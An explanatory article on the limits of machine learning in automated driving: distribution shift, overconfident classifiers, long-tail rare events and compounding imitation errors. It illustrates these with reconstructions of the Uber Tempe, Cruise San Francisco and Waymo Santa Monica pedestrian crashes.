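# Why machine learning struggles on unstructured roads: unpredictable pedestrians, poor lane markings and bad weather

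## How driving software learns, and what changes when the road does

An automated vehicle uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers build much of that software with machine learning. They record traffic, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the recorded examples. This method works well on roads that resemble the recordings, but less well on unstructured roads, meaning roads where software cannot rely on lanes, on the usual categories of traffic or on people following the rules. A road may be unstructured permanently, because nobody ever painted lanes on it, or temporarily, during roadworks or flooding.

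Two kinds of product use this technology, and they differ in who handles problems. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises at all times. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within stated limits, with no human ready to take over. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, classes the industry's Levels 1 and 2 as assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as ADS. Its definition of an ADS is slightly wider than the one above because a Level 3 system may hand control back to a person. A product's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive an entire city trip (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026), but it counts as assistance because the driver has to watch the road and step in when needed. Waymo's robotaxis are ADS. Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistance staff, who respond to a driverless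 car's requests for help without steering it directly.

### From sensors to a steering command

Most of these cars carry several cameras, and many add lidar and radar. A camera captures the colour and fine detail that the software needs to read signs, road markings and traffic lights, but a single image shows distance only indirectly. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, day or night. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. Its picture is coarse, but it measures an object's speed directly and works better in fog. Wheel sensors, motion sensors and satellite positioning track the car itself.

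Companies disagree about which sensors a self-driving car needs. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxi uses only cameras. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs roughly ten times as much per vehicle as a comparable Tesla's.

Many systems also store a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs, signs and lights made in advance. The car compares its sensor readings with the map to work out where it is, and the software doesn't have to detect every lane from scratch. But the map doesn't include anything added after it was surveyed, such as cones put down by a road crew.

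In the classical design, the data then pass through a chain of modules. Perception finds what is around the car and gives each object a category, position and speed. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's path, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. If perception labels a man pushing a handcart along the kerb as a parked car, prediction will probably forecast that he stays still, and planning will leave the margin that suits a parked car, even if both modules work as designed.

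The modular chain lets engineers inspect each stage's output, find the faulty stage and replace it. But the stages fit together badly, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Perception teams may optimise detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the prediction stage may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or directly to controls. Engineers train the whole network at once, so they can use errors in the final path to adjust even the earliest layers. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some end-to-end models skip perception and prediction altogether, while others keep object detection or depth estimation as side tasks, partly so that people can inspect what the network has picked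 up. Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, is the best-known commercial example. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

They also argue that scale has changed what such models can do, and that models trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond sensibly to odd pedestrians and construction zones without being explicitly programmed to. End-to-end models remove the interfaces between modules but still depend on recordings, and the same overview acknowledges that networks copying human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse or absent.

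### Training on the average

Write x for an input, such as the camera images of one scene, and y for the right output, which may be a label that a person attached or the path that a human driver took. The network's output is f(x; θ), where θ stands for its adjustable numbers. A loss function ℓ measures how far that output lies from y. Given n recorded examples, training searches for the θ that makes this average as small as possible:

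(1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Engineers then test the software on recordings they kept out of training. A low error on these recordings is good evidence of how the software will perform on the road only if future scenes come from the same probability distribution as the recorded ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, call this the closed-world assumption and note that current learning-based methods depend on it. The assumption fails under distribution shift, when the statistics of the training data differ from those of the road where the system drives.

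Even when the assumption holds, the formula can hide poor performance in rare situations, because it weights each situation by how often it appears in the recordings. Suppose 98% of situations have plenty of examples and the network gets 99.5% of them right, while the remaining 2% have almost none and it gets 60% right. Overall accuracy is still 98.7%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses this same decomposition to show how a model can score well on a standard test and still be unreliable over large parts of what it will encounter.

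The plain average also doesn't account for harm. An error in locating a child adds to the loss by the same rule as an error in locating a shadow, unless someone weights them differently. Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that multiplies each situation by its consequences. This is sensible, but someone still has to list the situations and assign a value to the consequences of each.

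In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested how much the same-distribution assumption matters in practice for trajectory predictors, the networks that forecast where road users will go. They first split about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset at random into training and test sets. Across five models, one of them a deliberately crude baseline, the distance between the true end point and the nearest of six forecasts grew by an average of 0.6% on the test scenes. They then held back the 15% of scenes with the most bystanders, meaning road users with no bearing on the car's decision, and deleted the bystanders before testing. This should leave the forecasts unchanged if a model relies only on the road users that matter, but the error grew by 21%.

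Some of that rise may have occurred because busy scenes are harder for any model, even one trained on them. The effect also depends on the measure. The collision rate of the forecast paths fell by about 22%, perhaps because the researchers had deleted road users that the paths would otherwise have hit. Still, all the scenes came from one dataset, with the same sensors and labelling, so moving to a new country would change more than this test did.

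### Four ways a road can stop matching the recordings

"Distribution shift" covers problems that need different fixes, so it helps to identify which part of the link between scene and answer has changed.

Fog makes a pedestrian look different from most of those in the training recordings, but the car should still yield. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct response to the scene does not. Training on more foggy recordings helps unless the fog hides the pedestrian completely, because training cannot recover information that never reached the sensor.

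A city with more motorcycles changes the mix of objects, even if each motorcycle looks exactly like those in the training data. If a distant shape fits a bicycle and a motorcycle equally well, and the training recordings held nine bicycles for every motorcycle, a well-trained network gives "bicycle" a probability of 90%. That is correct on the roads where it was trained, but where the two are equally common, the correct probability is 50%. There the network systematically mistakes motorcycles for bicycles and predicts that they will arrive later than they do. This is comparatively easy to fix, because an engineer who knows the new mix can reweight the network's outputs.

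Driving software may have no category for the autorickshaw, the three-wheeled taxi common in Indian road data. Reweighting can't fix this because there is no output to reweight. Someone has to add the category, collect examples and find out how the vehicle tends to move.

Cones that override lane markings pose a different problem. In nearly every training recording, the correct path runs between the painted lines, but at roadworks it may cross them. The input has changed too, because the cones are in the picture, but the main problem is that the lines, previously the best predictor of the correct path, no longer predict it. The clearest examples of this kind of change come from traffic law. A right turn on a red light is legal in most of the United States but forbidden in New York City unless a sign permits it, and a junction where the turn is legal can look identical to one where it is not.

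In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, compares two situations. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but here the correct response depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Adding data is an awkward fix for this kind of change, because the older examples that support a different response are still correct on most roads.

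Li and colleagues find that most research on distribution shift in driving studies how changes in weather, light and sensors affect perception, while some studies how changes in place, traffic rules and social norms affect prediction and planning. These changes can also happen together, as on a rainy evening in a new city, where the weather, light, place and traffic rules may all differ at once.

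### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

The network often has no good way to indicate low confidence when it encounters an autorickshaw.

A typical classifier computes one score per category and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a classifier with four categories gives an autorickshaw a score of 5 for motorcycle, 2 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for pedestrian. The probability of "motorcycle" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 148.4 / 159.5, which is 93%.

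If all four scores were 10 lower, as might happen with an object that resembles nothing on the list, softmax would still give motorcycle 93%. It depends only on the differences between scores, so the result doesn't show that every score was poor. Because the probabilities must add up to 100% over the listed names, the 93% only compares motorcycle with car, truck and pedestrian, and doesn't indicate whether any of the four is right.

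Engineers have partial remedies. They can add a category for "other obstacle", but the network will then recognise only the kinds of obstacle it was trained on. Lidar returns points from a solid object whether or not the network can classify it, so a planner can keep clear of something unidentified. Many researchers have tried to detect out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike anything well represented in the training data) by scoring how unusual each input is. One common baseline that Pal and colleagues list uses the highest softmax probability as the score, which would treat the autorickshaw in the example above as a fairly ordinary motorcycle. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, and can catch cases that the softmax score misses.

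This matters a lot for robotaxis, because remote assistance usually begins with a request from the car. Koopman calls knowing when to ask for help a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be over-confident when its inputs are unusual. That is an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a measurement, but he does give one example. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

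### Counting what nobody has recorded

Pal and colleagues and Koopman both stress a problem separate from distribution shift. An event can belong fully to the distribution a system trained on and still be missing from the recordings because it is rare. Koopman compares this to learning a lottery's payouts from a million purchased tickets. The sample is large, unbiased and drawn from the right lottery, but it almost certainly contains no jackpot.

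The long tail is the large set of events that are individually rare but common when taken together. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the problem they pose to a combination of two facts. Safety-critical events are rare, and driving scenes vary in so many ways that the few recorded events are spread thinly across a huge range of possible scenes. Engineers use the term "edge case" for a rare situation that the system was not designed or trained to handle well. Koopman defines the term by the training data alone, so a winter parka is an edge case for a car trained only in summer.

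A record can be used to estimate how much is missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. In the modern form, which Lee and Böhme (2024) set out in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, the estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

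Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 400 of them are of kinds it has seen only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of an unrecorded kind is about 400/10,000, or 4%. This is because an event picked at random from the record has a 4% chance of having no other event of its kind among the remaining 9,999. If the next event on the road is like a random pick from the record, the same odds should apply to it.

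For a sample this large the estimate is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error is at most about 0.62/n, which for 10,000 events comes to a typical error of no more than 0.8 percentage points. The bigger uncertainties lie in the set-up:

- The method assumes that past and future events are independent draws from one distribution. If the 10,000 events come from Phoenix, the 4% is about Phoenix. It gives no warning about Mumbai.
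- Somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. "Animal on the road" is one kind or fifty, depending on whether a dog by day and three loose horses at dusk belong together. Pal and colleagues show the effect on recordings from body-worn motion sensors. As they split 14 activities more finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the same data yielded 44 kinds and then 78, and the share of probability in thinly covered kinds went up. Under their finest definition about 95% of it sat on kinds with fewer than five examples. That percentage belongs to wearables, not to driving, but the mechanism is general.
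- The 4% counts events and ignores harm. A new kind of litter and a new kind of collision weigh the same.

The estimate also helps explain a calculation in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, which Koopman (2018) presented at a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, or about a thousand in a billion-mile test programme. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers meet every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers meet only about 1% of them. Fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

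Both cars have the same safety record before the repairs, but their logs differ in the number of one-offs, meaning kinds of surprise that appear only once. With 100 possible kinds, hardly any surprise in the log is a one-off, and Good and Turing's formula puts the chance that the next surprise will be a new kind close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise in the log is a one-off, and the formula puts that chance at about 99%. Whether real roads are closer to the first case or the second is an empirical question. Koopman thinks the tail is heavy and that training won't eliminate it in the foreseeable future.

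### How small errors add up

A car's movements affect what it sees next, which the discussion so far has left out. If the car drifts towards the kerb, its next camera image comes from nearer the kerb, and there may be no recordings of careful human drivers in that position.

This matters most for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy what human drivers did. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly it can go in theory. Let ε be the network's error rate on the states that the human visited, T the number of steps, and J the total cost of a drive when each step costs between 0 and 1. Write π* for the human's way of driving and π for the network's. Then

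J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, or ten seconds for a car that decides ten times a second, the expected number of errors on the recorded states is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times more. The extra factor arises if all the expected error falls in the first step, giving the car a 10% chance of going wrong at once. If it then never returns to a familiar state, each of the 100 steps has a cost of 1, so the expected extra cost is 10% of 100, or 10.

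*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the total penalty does grow with the square of the number of steps. But the bound describes the worst case and is not a sensible forecast. The total can never exceed one per step, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes explicit. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound reaches that maximum at 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving, and beyond that it rules out nothing.

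The extra cost depends on whether the car can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove that it is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert drives from then on. With u at 5, the example above gives 0.5 instead of 10. For a ten-centimetre drift, u is small on a wide road but may be larger beside a concrete barrier. However, this bound holds only if ε is the error rate on the states that the network itself reaches, and ordinary recordings don't contain those.

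Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the half-trained network drive, have an expert supply the right action for each state it gets into, and add these examples to the next round of training. They tried it on a kart-racing video game and on Super Mario Bros. Bad mistakes on public roads can hurt people, which is one reason driving companies rely so heavily on simulation. A closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions change what it meets next, can reveal failures that a comparison with a fixed recording cannot.

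Industry practice has moved past pure copying. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage method. The network first learns by imitation, to reach a competent baseline, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, often in simulation, and is rewarded for safe margins and smooth driving. They think the second stage could make a system safer than human drivers in rare events. It addresses both gaps in the formula, since engineers can stage rare events at will and the network practises on the consequences of its own actions. But a simulator can produce only the kinds of events that people or software have built into it, and Nebot and Berrio Perez list reward design, simulation fidelity and computing cost as open problems.

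### Limiting the road instead

A company whose software does well only on roads like its recordings can also restrict the roads the software drives on. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, speeds, weather and times in which an ADS is approved to drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) defines it as the conditions for which a company designs the system, which also include the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In Austin, Waymo began inside a fixed service area and widened it as operating data came in.

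Regulators have started to build on the idea. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The March draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and expected road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

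An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude shifts that someone can name in advance. A robotaxi that never leaves Phoenix, for example, doesn't need to handle autorickshaws. But an ODD can't exclude every rare event, because one can happen on a dry street at noon, inside the approved area, without violating any listed condition. Conditions also change during a trip. If the ODD excludes dense fog, the car must distinguish it from light fog while driving into it, which is another judgement that depends on the sensors and, often, on training data.

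## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: two pedestrians the software misread

A car restricted to approved conditions can still injure someone if its software misreads them. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. On 2 October 2023 a driverless robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi stopped briefly, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

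In both cases the sensors had detected the pedestrian well before the impact. Uber's software never recognised that the woman in Tempe was walking across the road, and Cruise's software lost track of where the woman in San Francisco was.

### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a test automated driving system, which used lidar, radar, cameras and a detailed map of the route. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m. the car was in the right-hand through lane at about 45 mph, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) further up the road.

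In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
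| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software registers an emergency |
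| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | The operator takes the wheel |

The car began to slow 1.5 seconds before impact for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. At that point the software planned to steer around her on the right, but by 1.2 seconds before impact there was no longer room.

### How each new label erased her movement

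Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal assigned to its category. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier positions. Estimating speed from positions takes at least two of them:

speed = (p₂ − p₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

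where p₁ and p₂ are the positions at times t₁ and t₂. With only one position left, the software had no speed to work with, and it usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. This happened at 4.2 seconds and again at 2.6 seconds. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the goal attached to it pointed the wrong way. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it.

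The software assigned no goal to objects it labeled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

A much simpler forecast, that Herzberg would keep walking across the road at an ordinary pace, would have worked better. When the car was 3.9 seconds away, she had just entered the left through lane, which was 4.1 metres wide. At 1.5 metres per second, she would cover 5.9 metres before the car arrived, which would put her in its lane. This forecast works without knowing whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else.

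Labelling Herzberg a pedestrian would not have fully solved the problem, because Uber's software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept detecting that person and labelling them a pedestrian, which it never did for Herzberg. Yet Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians on test drives, and the company trained operators for these encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies.

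### The one-second delay before braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software gave no alert when the second began.

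Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. Braking hard for objects that aren't there is also dangerous, especially to drivers behind the car. But the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. After the delay, the software braked within the limits if that could still prevent a collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

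Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would still have applied. Braking that starts from zero and grows at 5 m/s³ for 1.2 seconds reduces speed by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. The car would still have reached her at well over 30 mph. The software needed to start braking seconds earlier, when it was predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane.

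### The operator and the company

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. That night she was streaming a television show on her phone. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

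NTSB also found that Uber had weakened its own safeguards:

- In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also log unusual events on a tablet.
- It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.
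- It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.
- It switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the test software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but it suggests that a feature already in the car could have prevented her death. The NTSB said that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

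Uber stopped all road testing the next day and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even if it could only soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car again carried two people. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. But when the NTSB published its findings, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so the new software had not been tested on a real road like the one in Tempe. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

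### San Francisco: a person thrown into the lane

The San Francisco crash began when a human driver hit a woman crossing 5th Street at night against the pedestrian signal. She had walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where the driver's Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The driver left the scene.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and filed a redacted copy of Exponent's review with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The review relies heavily on Cruise's documents, data and engineers, but it is detailed, and parts of it are unflattering to the company.

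The robotaxi had detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. As the Nissan approached her, the software's forecasts of their movements became consistent with a collision between them. But the software used those forecasts only to check whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. The planner did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, or for where she might go if it did.

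The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did and carried her on its bonnet and roof. She fell into the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Within a second of the first impact, the robotaxi was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. From then on it registered only an unknown object and some occupied space ahead. It began to brake and steer right a quarter of a second before impact, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

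Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. It also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The conclusion about a human driver seems fair, but the one about the robotaxi is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command at least 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the woman completely. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline, and software doesn't need 2 to 3 seconds to react. Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the robotaxi had several possible ways to avoid the first impact.

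### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a stopping manoeuvre based partly on what the car had hit and where. It classified each impact as front, rear, left side or right side, using the object's tracked position just before contact.

That position was wrong. The woman was lying in front of the car, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on for tracking. They detected only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to get clear of traffic. It is a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered, which would have kept the car where it was.

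The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no need to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because its monitoring system detected the left rear wheel turning differently from the others, treated this as a fault and ordered an immediate stop, not because it had found a person. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting her. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

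The woman survived with severe injuries. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that day's briefings with officials. Staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not told them about the dragging. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a Stanford commentator, points out that the lawyers also represented General Motors, Cruise's owner, and wrote almost nothing about dealings between the two companies.

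Cruise stopped all its driving nationwide, updated the software and filed a safety recall in November 2023. Its chief executive resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise had not resumed driverless service by then, so the software update was never tested under those conditions.

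### Were these failures of machine learning?

Much of what went wrong came from parts of the systems that were not learned from data. Uber's engineers chose to discard an object's past positions when its label changed, to assign no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks, and to delay emergency braking. Cruise's engineers chose how the car should respond to each kind of collision, and its map contained an error. One could reasonably object that these design errors are weak evidence about the limits of machine learning.

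The objection is strong for Tempe. Crossing away from a crosswalk is ordinary behavior on a city road, and Uber was already training its operators for it. The NTSB accepted that any automated driving system has difficulty identifying objects, but concluded that Uber should have expected mistakes and built in protection against them. Keeping an object's past positions is a simple protection that doesn't require a better neural network.

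But the bad rules did so much harm because the labels were unstable. The NTSB does not specify which parts of Uber's perception software were trained, though a system that sorts sensor data into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles almost certainly relied on machine learning. Even with its bad rules, the old software could have predicted Herzberg's crossing from her speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, and the changing labels would have mattered much less if it had kept her past positions. Either repair might have been enough, but Uber's simulation can't separate their effects because the new version both recognised her correctly and used better rules.

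It is also somewhat unclear why the software never labeled her correctly. In one passage, NTSB links this to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing there. If the first account is right, a design choice may have affected the labels too, and training is less to blame.

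The San Francisco crash is harder to classify. Exponent describes Cruise's prediction module as a deep-learning model, and its forecasts before the Nissan's impact seem reasonable, but the planner failed to use them to anticipate the collision. The car dragged the pedestrian after the crash because the software had her position wrong. The wrong label did not cause the dragging, because Cruise's collision rules treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user. More training would not have let the lidar detect anything through the front of the car, although better perception might have used the pedestrian's legs in the camera image. Few recordings show a person in that position, but Exponent did not test whether a lack of examples caused the failure.

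Replacing the hand-written rules with an end-to-end model would remove some of these errors, since such a model need not discard a track when a label changes. But it might not respond correctly after running someone over, because ordinary driving recordings contain hardly any examples. A broad rule may work better here than more data. Koopman suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a robotaxi should wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe before it moves. Cruise's software could have followed that rule without locating the woman, because it had already registered a collision and was treating whatever it had hit as a vulnerable road user. The drawback is that more robotaxis would block traffic after minor collisions, which is the problem the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to solve.

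## Santa Monica 2026: a child steps out from behind a parked car

In Tempe and San Francisco, the pedestrians were in view for several seconds before the cars hit them. In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, an SUV hid a nine-year-old girl from a Waymo robotaxi until she ran into the road.

At about 8:30 that morning, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. The empty car turned left onto 24th Street and passed a line of vehicles on its left. The girl ran out from behind the SUV. The robotaxi braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries, and fire department staff checked her and let her go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting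 child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

Official accounts differ on why the SUV, a Chevrolet Suburban, was stopped. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, describes it as double-parked and mentions a crossing guard, other children and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. But NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing for the stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and ran into the road between it and the SUV. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, but they draw on video from the school and the robotaxi, so the SUV was probably waiting in traffic. That would call for more caution from a passing driver, because a parked car is often empty, while children are likely to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time.

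After the impact, the robotaxi stopped almost at once. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb. Koopman had proposed a similar wait for human approval after the Cruise crash.

### What the investigators are asking

Waymo says its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and nothing the investigators have published contradicts this. But the car could still have approached too fast, and NHTSA is asking whether it should already have been going more slowly, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

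NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It said it would examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Waymo's reply reproduces the agency's more detailed questions, including how the company maps school zones and how its cars detect and classify groups of children. A good map can show where a school is, but the car needs its sensors to detect children outside it.

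The car was within its approved operating conditions, according to a copy of Waymo's crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The road was dry and the weather was clear. When those conditions include streets near schools at drop-off time, the software determines how cautiously the car drives there.

The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The preliminary findings don't give the robotaxi's speed in the slower zone. It could have kept to the limit there, since a car leaving at 15 mph can reach 17 mph within about 4 metres under gentle acceleration. Driving 8 mph below the 25 mph limit doesn't show that it was driving cautiously, because it may have slowed for the school or may still have been gaining speed after its turn.

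As of the latest reports, neither investigation had reached a public conclusion. In March 2026 the NTSB said all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. In November, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned NHTSA's evaluation but reported no outcome.

### How much a lower speed would have helped

A car that brakes at a constant rate a, slowing from speed v₀ to v₁, travels a distance

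d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a

At a braking rate a of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the robotaxi needed about 3.6 metres and 0.7 seconds to slow from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to 6 mph (2.7 m/s). A car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped within those 3.6 metres if its starting speed had been √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. This speed doesn't depend on the choice of 7 m/s², because the braking rate cancels out.

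Going 1 mph slower could turn a 6 mph impact into none, because braking removes the same amount of v² in every metre. The car therefore loses more speed with each metre as it slows. At 7 m/s², it is still doing about 8 mph one metre before it stops.

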